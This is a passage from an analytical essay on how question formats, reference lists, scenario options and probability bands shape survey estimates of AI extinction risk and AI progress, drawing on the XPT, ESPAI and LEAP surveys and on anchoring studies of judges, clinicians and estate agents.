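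With a world population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. In a cost-benefit calculation, this difference would outweigh every other factor.

The ratio between the two answers changed much less than the answers themselves. AI accounted for two fifths of the total risk in the first survey (2% of 5%) and half in the second. Two pairs of medians are weak evidence, but they suggest that a survey can show how people rank risks, or roughly how one risk compares with another, even when it cannot show how large they think either risk is.

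A two-by-two experiment would separate the effect of the number format from the effect of the examples. The survey filled in only two of the four cells:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | ? |
| One in X | ? | 1 in 15 million |

Suppose that percentages with examples gave a median of 0.5%, and one-in-X without examples gave 1 in 2,000. The examples alone would then lower the median tenfold, and the one-in-X format alone would lower it a hundredfold. Multiplying these effects gives a factor of 1,000, which leaves a further factor of 750 that appears only when the two changes are combined.

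Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament, a reader proposed something similar. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime).

The experiment should also use people who have not answered before. Everyone in the follow-up came from a sample that had already given percentages, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answer had been too high. An experiment of the same size, with 228 people per cell, would be large enough to clearly detect a tenfold difference between two medians, even if answers within each cell typically differed by a factor of a thousand.

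The institute has since tested the examples on their own. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the test in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The researchers surveyed the public again with a list that left out the least likely events, and several people simply chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thought these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might be using the lowest number to say that the risk is very small.

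Karger also described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that asks about events whose true probabilities are known. After a few hundred participants, some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a different format test by researchers at the institute, with 1,147 participants, but it asked about continuous quantities, so it doesn't show how best to ask about small chances.

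### ESPAI's extinction questions

AI researchers have answered such questions only in percentages. Besides one version of the extinction question, every ESPAI respondent gets a question about the probability that the long-run effect of HLMI will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. These are the medians for both kinds of question:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
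| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | | | 5% |

Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The medians make this difference look larger because people round their answers. Few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer at least 10%. A shift of 13 percentage points in the share giving at least 10% can therefore look like a doubling of the risk. Rounding also partly explains why the medians have been stable since 2016, since opinion could change a good deal without moving the median from 5%.

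None of the AI Impacts questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the probability its respondents assign to literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. The XPT asked a narrower question, which counted humanity as extinct only if about 5,000 people or fewer survived. Comparing the two surveys' percentages as if they measured the same risk would therefore be a mistake even if the question formats were identical.

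### Are the percentages too high or the odds too low?

Some readers think the follow-up showed that the percentages are meaningless. In their view, many people believe that AI-caused extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and they pick a number to express that. Everyday percentages mostly lie between 1 and 99, so 2% or 5% seems extremely low. We usually see odds for lotteries and lightning strikes, where only something like 1 in a million seems extremely low. One participant in the discussion of the XPT said that a 0.1% chance feels small but a 1 in 1,000 chance feels large. Research on medical risks by Stefania Pighin and colleagues supports this. They found in 2011 that people judge a chance to be greater when it is written as "1 in X" than when the same chance is written with a larger numerator.

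Karger gave Rodriguez the example of Lina Khan, who may have used percentages in this way. While Khan was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, a journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she was optimistic, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she answered that it was not zero but maybe 15%. Survey answers can be as offhand as her interview reply.

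AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem for ESPAI and gives several reasons:

- Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% is a confused way of writing a minuscule number, it is unclear what these answers mean.
- If running into examples of rare events lowered people's estimates so sharply, those who have thought most about the subject should give lower figures, since they will have come across such examples. Their figures are similar or somewhat higher.
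- The drop has been seen only once, and the lower answers need not be the more reliable ones.

The first argument is right about rounding, but answers of 5% can also arise because, under the model of equal shares, a yes-or-no question pulls answers towards 50%. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in a million and has a λ of 0.1 will report 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.0001%, or about 5%. This pull is a quarter of the size found for inflation. But no single λ can account for all the answers, because one large enough to produce 5% would leave nobody at 0% or 1%, so the pull can explain at most some respondents' answers.

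The second argument is stronger, though less so for answers of 50%, which may mean "don't know". The third is weak, because people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and their worry could hide any downward effect of learning about rare events. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. As AI Impacts points out, this shows that worried researchers did not inflate the result by taking part in larger numbers. It also shows that people can arrive at 5% without a developed view.

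The effect of these distortions depends on whether we use the median or the average. On the version of the question where 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, the median was 5%. If every answer below 10% really meant one in a million, that median would fall to one in a million, but the average could not fall below 3.8%, because 38% of the sample would still be giving at least 10%. On the version where 51% gave at least 10%, neither the median nor the average could fall below 5%. The average is more easily distorted by high answers, since a few respondents who write 50% for "don't know" can raise it by several points. So either summary may be inflated while the other is fairly sound. Reporting the share of respondents above 1%, 10% and 50% would let readers judge both problems.

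The opposite view is that the percentages are roughly right and the examples lowered the second set of answers. The examples could have acted as anchors, which had very large effects in the Many Labs project. The respondents who chose the lowest number on the shortened list fit this explanation well. Some events on the original list were also as rare as winning a big lottery, which may have suggested to respondents that the designers thought extinction was similarly unlikely.

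If the risk stayed constant, the low answer of a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction over 78 years would mean that humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million. The median respondent, a college graduate filling in an online form, probably did not believe this. A 5% chance by 2100 implies about 1,500 years at a constant risk, which is gloomy but not absurd. Respondents need not think the risk is constant, though, and most have probably never considered either implication.

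The evidence partly supports both readings. The percentages probably overstate the beliefs of people who consider the risk remote, since the scale gives them little room near zero and every influence pushes their answers upwards. The figure of 1 in 15 million is a worse estimate of what the public believes, because at least some respondents chose an answer by its position on a list. People without a settled number may believe nothing more precise than "very unlikely", which is compatible with both answers.

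A poll that used verbal response options had similar results. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 or 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely", and only 9% chose "moderately likely" or more for the next 10 years and 22% for the next 50. Most people evidently think AI-caused extinction is a remote possibility, but their answers don't distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100 million.

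Practice with probabilities seems to help people use the bottom of the scale. The superforecasters in the XPT typed percentages, and their median estimates of extinction by 2100 were all below 1%, at 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. A few of the tournament's participants gave estimates as low as 1 in 100 billion for AI. These results don't show whether the superforecasters would have answered differently if asked for odds, and the institute had not tried that format on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview.

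### Scales with more room at the bottom

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the part of the scale where answers cluster. In 2000 Steven Woloshin and colleagues tested a scale for health risks that uses a drawing of a magnifying glass to enlarge the range from 0% to 1%. Bruine de Bruin and two colleagues used such a scale in a 2011 study of swine flu to distinguish people who felt invulnerable from people who had rounded a small chance down to 0%.

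For AI risk, the magnifying glass would clarify what answers of 0% and 1% mean, but it would help less with answers of 5%, which lie outside the enlarged part. It also introduces its own bias, because giving a large share of the page to chances below 1% suggests that sensible answers lie there, just as a list of short viewing times suggested that most people watch little television.

A logarithmic slider gives small chances more space by making every tenfold increase the same length, so the distance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is the same as the distance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the designer has to choose where the line starts, and that choice determines the midpoint. The midpoint is 1 in 1,000 if the slider starts at 1 in a million, and 1 in 100,000 if it starts at 1 in 10 billion. Respondents who leave the marker near the middle because they have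 no opinion would appear to hold very different beliefs on the two sliders, and on an ordinary slider they would appear to believe in an even chance.

The table shows what two invented respondents would report if each shifted their answer a tenth of the way towards the middle of the line.

| Belief | Ordinary slider, 0% to 100% | Logarithmic, from 1 in a million | Logarithmic, from 1 in 10 billion |
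|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

On the ordinary slider, two people whose beliefs differ by a factor of 50,000 give answers that differ by a factor of two. The logarithmic sliders keep their answers far apart, but the person who believes 5% reports too little, and the lower the scale starts, the less they report. Organisers who use a logarithmic slider should randomise where the scale starts and compare the medians. They should also give respondents who think the event is impossible a separate box for 0%, for the same reason that sceptics about HLMI need a box for "never".

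### Ladders and comparisons

A reference ladder shows respondents where familiar risks, such as death by lightning or a car accident, fall on the scale. The follow-up to the XPT survey used one. Judging by its results, a ladder changes answers more than any other device, and the test with the shortened list suggests that much of this effect comes from the lowest risk on the list.

An example probability can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that a given person in the United States will die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying by lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the real figure at around 1 in 50,000, so one example cut the error from a factor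 of at least 20 to less than 1.5.

This was a single guess, and Karger said that nobody knew yet whether examples help on average. Rodriguez could also reason from one risk to the other because lightning and stings are both rare accidents outdoors. Lightning deaths aren't evidence about AI, so for AI risk the lightning figure can do little more than give people a feel for the size of the numbers. To narrow the gap between lightning and AI, Karger suggests asking first about events with good statistics and then about harder ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now.

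Morris describes a method, adapted from experiments on perception, in which respondents see one comparison at a time and say only whether the risk is higher or lower. As with the repeated choices that economists have used for inflation, respondents never have to produce a number. The organisers could stop when the answer lies between two neighbouring comparisons. The first comparison could still act as an anchor, so its position should vary at random.

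All such comparisons depend on respondents knowing or believing the quoted figure. In a comment on Morris's plan, Stan Pinsent suggests that respondents instead first pick an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This avoids the lightning comparison, but the number of bands below 1% becomes a source of partition dependence.

Bets are an older alternative. An interviewer offers a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a stated probability, then adjusts that probability until the respondent has no preference. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that researchers tried this with medical specialists on cancer of the oesophagus. The specialists found many of the bets hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical, and the procedure took too long. Asking them to picture 100 patients with given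 characteristics worked no better, since the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands. They also disliked a line marked only with 0, 0.5 and 1, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. A bet on human extinction would have the further problem that the prize could not be paid if the event happened.

### Breaking the event into steps

Respondents could also estimate the probability of each link in a chain of events, and the analyst could multiply them. These probabilities will usually be far from zero, where people have more experience and the percentage scale works well.

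The XPT's own questions show what this might reveal. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. Taken together, the medians imply that a catastrophe of that kind would lead to extinction about 30% of the time. For the superforecasters, with 9% and 1%, the figure is about 11%. (These ratios are rough, because the two medians may belong to different people.)

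The smallest qualifying catastrophe would leave more than seven billion people alive. To count as extinction, it would have to leave only about 5,000, which would take roughly six successive tenfold reductions in the number of survivors. For the experts' 30% to be right, each reduction would need a probability of about 82%, given the one before. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Morris's plan, suspects that many forecasters have a loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population in mind when they answer questions about extinction. Grilo proposes asking about the intermediate stages and expects this to produce much lower estimates of extinction.

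Asking for the probability of each step toward a catastrophe and multiplying the answers does not necessarily give a more faithful estimate. The result is biased downwards when people hesitate to give a step a probability near 100%. A respondent with no opinion who answers 50% for each of six steps ends up with 1.6%, and with ten steps the result is 0.1%, so the analyst can lower the estimate by adding steps. Dividing the event by cause has the opposite effect. Somebody who gives 1% each to extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pandemics and climate change has assigned about 5% to extinction overall, and a longer list of causes would raise the total.

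Pinsent makes a modest suggestion that avoids choosing between these biases, which is to show respondents what their answers imply and let them revise. Someone who had put the risk from all pandemics at 1% and from natural ones at 0.8% would learn that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the danger. Someone who had written 5% for extinction could be shown that this is 1 in 20, and someone who had written 1 in 15 million that this is 0.000007%. If most respondents changed their answers after seeing the same number in the other format, the organisers would know that the first answers had depended on the format. To find out whether the revised answers were any better, they would have to show a random half of the sample the odds first and the other half the percentage first, and check whether the two halves gave similar final answers.

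## Offering scenarios, impact levels or risk bands to choose from

Some surveys ask respondents to choose a description instead of giving a number. The options may be scenarios, levels of impact, or probability bands with verbal labels. Descriptions suit questions with no natural unit, such as how far AI will have come by 2030, but they make the choice of options matter even more. Respondents filling in a blank can always write a lower number, but those choosing from a list can't go below its least dramatic description, however high the designers have set it. Labeling that option "slow" also implies that faster progress would be normal. Respondents who expect a future that fits none of the descriptions still have to pick one.

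### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP described three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of its panellists would then choose each one as "best matching" the general level of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the question, which runs to more than three pages. A capability counts if some AI system can do the task as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's salary, whether or not anybody uses it.

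| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Rapid but incremental advances, for instance in solar cells | Years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
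| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Do it faster than most people in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

In the slow scenario, AI can also book a week's family holiday and make a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's release. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and 23% "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The middle half of the experts' answers for "rapid" ran from 10% to 30%.

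### Nothing below "slow"

Soon after the report appeared in November 2025, a critic objected that the list had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, which already seemed extremely ambitious to the critic. The critic put the chance of AI gaining the abilities in that scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. A panellist who agreed would have had to divide the votes among three scenarios that all seemed nearly impossible.

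One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" means closest, so a vote for "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than that scenario describes, and a vote for "rapid" also covers worlds with more. The author said that more scenarios would have burdened respondents and made their answers worse, that the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range.

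The first reply is a fair account of how a careful panellist should answer, but it changes the meaning of the 28%, which becomes the predicted vote for the slow scenario or anything below it. The first version of the report described this outcome both as progress that plateaus close to current levels and as AI that is widely useful without being transformative. A vote for "slow" fits both descriptions, though they are different futures.

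The burden on respondents is a good reason not to add a fourth long scenario, but a weaker reason to leave out a one-line option such as "less progress than any of these", which would take a few seconds to read. The other questions don't fully make up for the missing option. The one with the widest range asks about AI's impact on society by 2040, and a respondent could expect modest abilities in 2030 but a large impact ten years later.

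The critic and the panel also disagreed about how demanding the slow scenario was. According to the same author, some panellists thought that AI had already achieved it in 2025. The disagreement may come partly from how people read phrases such as "respectable short stories", and partly from the scenarios' bundling of several abilities that need not advance together. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of 2030 or earlier, and the median superforecaster said 2028. On software, then, many panellists expected AI to pass the slow scenario. Forecasters expected robots to take longer. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, although that question set stricter conditions than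 the slow scenario does. A panellist who expects moderate or rapid progress in software but less than slow progress in robotics has to decide which matters more, and the answer doesn't show which they chose.

A split-sample experiment could test the effect of the missing option by showing a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with less progress than "slow". If the author's reply is right, the new scenario would take votes only from "slow", and "rapid" would stay at 23%. Under the model of equal shares with λ = 0.4, it would take votes from all three original scenarios. The share for "rapid" would drop to about 20%, and "slow" and the new scenario together would get about 35%, up from 28% for "slow" alone. Another random group could read the original three scenarios labelled "A", "B" and "C", which would show how much the word "slow" affected the answers.

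### Vote shares and probabilities

The first version of the report also misstated the panellists' predictions. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the panellists had been asked for a share of votes, which is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance that 2030 will look most like the slow scenario, a 70% chance of the moderate one and a 10% chance of the rapid one. The panellist also expects people to disagree in 2030 about which scenario they are living in:

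| What 2030 looks like | Chance | Vote for "slow" | Vote for "moderate" | Vote for "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 20% | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Moderate progress | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Rapid progress | 10% | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Expected share of the vote | | 28.5% | 49.5% | 22% |

This panellist thinks the chance of rapid progress is only 10%, but the vote they expect for "rapid" is 0.2 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% + 0.1 × 70%, or 22%. Their answers would almost exactly match LEAP's published averages. A panellist who expected a unanimous vote whatever happened would have to put the chance of rapid progress at 23% to give the published answer. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress, and expected the votes to split as in the table, would still answer 20% for "rapid".

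Some panellists probably answered the simpler question of how likely each scenario was. Three pages of scenarios followed the question, with no reminder at the end of what it had asked. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The report gave a third version in a footnote, which described the question as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. Many respondents also misinterpreted a LEAP question about AI tutoring in schools, so Murphy and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

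The institute accepted the criticism and changed the text. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario and 28% will say the slow one. The institute also corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which had given a "28% chance" of the slow scenario. The new text matches the question, but it doesn't show which question the panellists had in mind when they answered.

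Asking about votes made sense because LEAP pays prizes for accuracy. In 2030 nobody will be able to measure objectively whether progress was "slow", but the institute will be able to count votes. However, each answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Also asking panellists for their own probabilities would separate the two, though the institute could never score those probabilities.

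*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used the same scenarios with different wording, asking for the probability that each would be the most common choice of an expert panel. The panellist in the table would answer 20%, 70% and 10%. The survey's 69 economists gave averages of 38.6% for slow, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid.

The lower figure for "rapid" is what we would expect if the new wording had removed the effect of a divided vote. Applying the vote pattern in the table to the economists' averages gives predicted shares of about 37%, 42% and 21%. That brings "rapid" close to LEAP's 23% but leaves "slow" well above LEAP's 28%. The wording can therefore explain only part of the difference, and the economists were probably more sceptical than LEAP's mixed panel of experts. They had also seen LEAP's preliminary averages (29.8%, 47.9%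 and 22.3%) on the same page as the question, which may have pulled their answers towards them.

Karger and colleagues report that the average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress, and they present this as an expectation of significant advances. Two of the three options count towards that total, so someone with no opinion who split the probability equally would have given 67%. If the survey had instead offered two options for slower progress and one for faster, the same person would have given 33%. The economists may well expect significant progress, but the 61.4% is weak evidence for it.

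### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 uses forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by impact, which is modelled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Its upper levels are for technologies comparable to the most important of a decade (Level 7, such as credit cards), century (Level 8, such as electricity), millennium (Level 9, such as agriculture) or epoch (Level 10, such as the rise of humans). Panellists divide 100% probability among the levels.

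In April and May 2026, the average expert put 35% on Level 8, 24% on Level 9 and 11% on Level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and the public expected less impact.

The top of the ladder works like an open top category. A panellist who expects AI to cure every disease and one who expects it to kill everybody may both choose Level 10, so the 11% is not an estimate of either outcome. At the bottom, Murphy and colleagues reported that in the first wave experts gave a 16% chance that AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder. That comparison might push sceptics' answers upwards, since few people want to rank AI with the video recorder. The rise of humans, at the top, might also push answers upwards by making "technology of the millennium" sound moderate. Both effects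 are guesses until somebody tests a ladder with different ends.

A tendency to choose middle options could also contribute, because "century" is the middle of the five levels from "year" to "epoch". It can't be the whole explanation, though, since superforecasters in the first wave saw the same levels and most often considered "decade" the likeliest.

The ladder is more useful for tracking changes, because the institute asked the same question twice, nine months apart. Each person's distribution over the levels can be averaged to give an expected level. Among experts who answered both times, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who rated "century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. The options were the same both times, so they can't have caused the rise, although a tendency to spread probability evenly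 across the options may have made it look smaller.

Individual answers were less steady than the averages. Of the participants who answered twice, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, where one level is the distance between credit cards and electricity. Some had presumably learned something in the meantime, but the similar shares moving in opposite directions suggest that many had no firm view of where AI belonged on the scale.

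### Extinction risk in seven bands

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, turned one of ESPAI's extinction questions into a choice of bands. They surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026, at which Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in the questionnaire both before and after. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares gave each answer the midpoint of its band:

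| Band | Label | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the average was 50.5%. When ESPAI asked AI researchers to write in a percentage, the median was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

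The bands could have raised the answers in several ways. Only one of the seven options covers risks below 5%, so someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 25 has to choose the same option as someone who thinks it is 1 in a billion. A respondent who would have written exactly 5% falls in the second band and counts as 12.5%. The labels may be more of a problem than the numbers. In ordinary speech, "possible but unlikely" could describe a 1 in 100 chance, but a respondent who chose by that label would count as 30%.

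The results before the talk are also what the list would produce if people had ticked bands at random. Random ticking would give a median in the 40–60% band, an average of 50% and a 57% share (four bands out of seven) at 40% or higher, and the actual share was also 57%. The audience was not simply guessing, because 61% chose the same band again about an hour later, compared with the one in seven expected from random ticking. Some may have remembered their first answer. Sincere opinions spread evenly over the seven bands would have given the same figures, so the match doesn't show how individuals chose. But this list does give an average of about 50% when the options, rather than a shared view of the risk, decide where the answers fall.

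Apart from the format, the Harvard survey differed from ESPAI in at least three ways. Its respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who were asked about the same statement in a 2023 poll. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out the regulation that some people may be counting on to prevent a catastrophe. Finally, the surveys were more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time.

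Each of these differences could have raised the answers, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge all of them. The two medians are about 45 percentage points apart, but neither survey has data to show how much, if anything, each of the four differences contributed. Self-selection could account for 35 points and the bands for very little, or the bands could account for 20. The change during the event is easier to interpret, because the bands were the same before and after. The average rose by 6 points, to 56.9%, though some people may have felt that a higher answer was expected after the talk.

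Kestin and Soares could have measured the effect of the bands by giving a random half of the audience a blank to fill in instead. Both halves would have been at the same talk and read the same question. Since 129 people answered before the talk, each version would have had about 65 respondents, enough to show whether the blank brought the median close to ESPAI's 5%.

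## How far expertise protects against these effects

The graduates whose extinction estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 were members of the public, as were most respondents in the experiments on lists and scales. Response formats may influence AI researchers and superforecasters less. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected that the format had affected the XPT's participants less than the public. The employee argued that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

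A critic accepted both points but replied that an effect can be much smaller than the public's and still be enormous. If switching to odds lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' answers by four, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 would drop from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. Both groups would have been affected far less than the public, yet they would be rating AI extinction about as likely as death by lightning, and their disagreement in the tournament would have almost disappeared.

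Nobody seems to have published that experiment with either group, so the evidence has to come from other professions.

### Clinicians and doctors

The closest match to the extinction question is a study of predicted violence, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (Slovic and Monahan, 1994). Slovic and Monahan described mental patients to 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists, with a median of 12 years in practice, and asked for the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. About half chose from a scale that ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The rest had a scale with five extra options below 10%, the lowest being "less than 1 chance in 1,000", and a single option for everything above 40%. They had already run the same comparison with 191 young adults, most of them students.

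| | Ordinary scale | Scale with small chances |
|---|---|---|
| Students: average probability | 44% | 12% |
| Students: answers above 40% | 48% | 3% |
| Students: patients judged dangerous | 37% | 31% |
| Clinicians: average probability | 41% | 19% |
| Clinicians: answers above 40% | 45% | 9% |
| Clinicians: patients judged dangerous | 33% | 33% |

Slovic and Monahan call the effect almost as large among clinicians as among students, but expertise seems to have helped somewhat. For the fourth patient, the students' average fell from 51% on the first scale to 13% on the second, while the clinicians' fell from 52% to 27%. These averages depend on the assumption that "greater than 40%" means 70%, but the share of answers above 40% doesn't. Among clinicians, that share was a fifth as large on the second scale as on the first.

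The scale hardly affected the clinicians' other judgments. They called a third of the patients dangerous whichever scale they used, and they ranked the patients in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). They apparently knew which patients worried them but had no fixed probability in mind for each one. Slovic and Monahan conclude that such numbers are reliable only for ranking patients. The effect appeared again when forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged summaries of real cases, which suggests that it was not caused by using invented patients.

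Doctors showed a similar split between numerical ratings and other judgments. Schwarz and colleagues had 67 Swedish hospital doctors and 80 first-year medical students rate the severity of six symptoms from 0 to 10. Each symptom came with the patient's report of how often it occurred, ticked on a list of mostly low or mostly high frequencies. The doctors' ratings averaged 4.1 with the low-frequency list and 3.0 with the high-frequency list, while the students' averaged 4.7 and 3.7, so experience gave no protection. But the list made no reliable difference to whether the doctors first suspected a physical or a psychological cause, while it changed the students' suspicions for three of the six symptoms. Schwarz and colleagues add that the doctors had only one symptom to go on and might have done better with a checklist they used routinely.

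Clinicians also react differently to the same risk depending on its format. In a 2000 study by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, described in *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than if they read "20% likely". The critic had similarly observed that 1 in 1,000 feels larger than 0.1%. If AI experts react the same way, they would express the same worry with a lower probability in odds than in percentages.

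### Judges and estate agents

Judges turn a sense of what a crime deserves into a number, much as forecasters turn a sense of how fast AI is moving into a date. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) asked 131 American judges to sentence a man who had stabbed someone to death in a bar. Some were asked for the sentence in years and the others in months. The average was 9.7 years among those who answered in years and 5.5 years among those who answered in months. Only 13 of the 60 judges who answered in months gave more than nine years, the median for the other group. Long experience as a judge did not reduce the gap.

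Some states use months for lighter crimes and years for serious ones, so the unit may have hinted at how serious the case was. Rachlinski and colleagues think too few judges work under such rules to explain such a large difference. But they suspect that judges get used to the unit they normally use, which would weaken the effect in a real court.

Awards for mental anguish have no natural range, and the professionals' answers shifted much more on them. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, administrative law judges read about a plaintiff who mentioned a similar case on a television court show. When the plaintiff also mentioned that the winner had received $415,300, the median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000. Judges who had to explain their awards were no less susceptible, which is a reason to doubt that the XPT's written justifications removed any effect of its format. However,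 the judges may have taken the figure as a hint that the case was serious.

Even an uninformative number can affect experts' judgments. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews an experiment in which judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience sentenced a shoplifter after reading a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. They were told the number was random, but those who read the higher one gave longer sentences. In a second experiment, participants produced the demand themselves by throwing loaded dice. The higher number again led to longer sentences, although 79% of participants said it was irrelevant.

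The dice experiment is weaker evidence about experts than its fame suggests. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) describes the participants as experienced legal professionals, and Rachlinski and colleagues call the dice throwers judges, but according to Englich the dice throwers were junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal cases. Rachlinski and colleagues also wonder whether anybody took the dice seriously. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect (0.825 standard deviations) but a smaller or absent effect when the anchor was random or participants had incentives. The XPT and LEAP pay for accuracy, which may help with their short-term questions but not with questions about extinction.

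Estate agents are the other standard example. In a 1987 experiment, agents and students toured a house and estimated its value, and both groups gave higher estimates when the listing price was higher. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* revisited the comparison and found an anchoring index of 67% for agents, meaning that their estimates differed by about two thirds as much as the listing prices did. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since a listing price normally contains information about the house. The effect looks tiny in actual sales, where an analysis of more than 14,000 transactions found that overpricing a home by 10% to 20% raised its sale price by $117 to $163.

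Meta-analyses don't settle whether experts are less prone to anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found clear anchoring (d = 0.58 in studies with a control group), some signs of publication bias and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise matters. It also describes a meta-analysis of negotiations in which professionals were less anchored than amateurs, but not significantly so. Another meta-analysis, of 84 effects, found stronger anchoring among people with relevant knowledge. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* concludes that expertise reduces anchoring, but notes that earlier studies have found weaker, similar and stronger anchoring in experts.

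### Three kinds of expertise

Part of the confusion probably comes from treating expertise as one thing, when it can mean knowing the subject, being practised at stating probabilities, or having already worked out an answer to the question.

The judges, doctors, clinicians and estate agents knew their subjects. Their knowledge kept the clinicians' rankings and the doctors' diagnoses steady, but it did much less to steady the numbers these experts gave.

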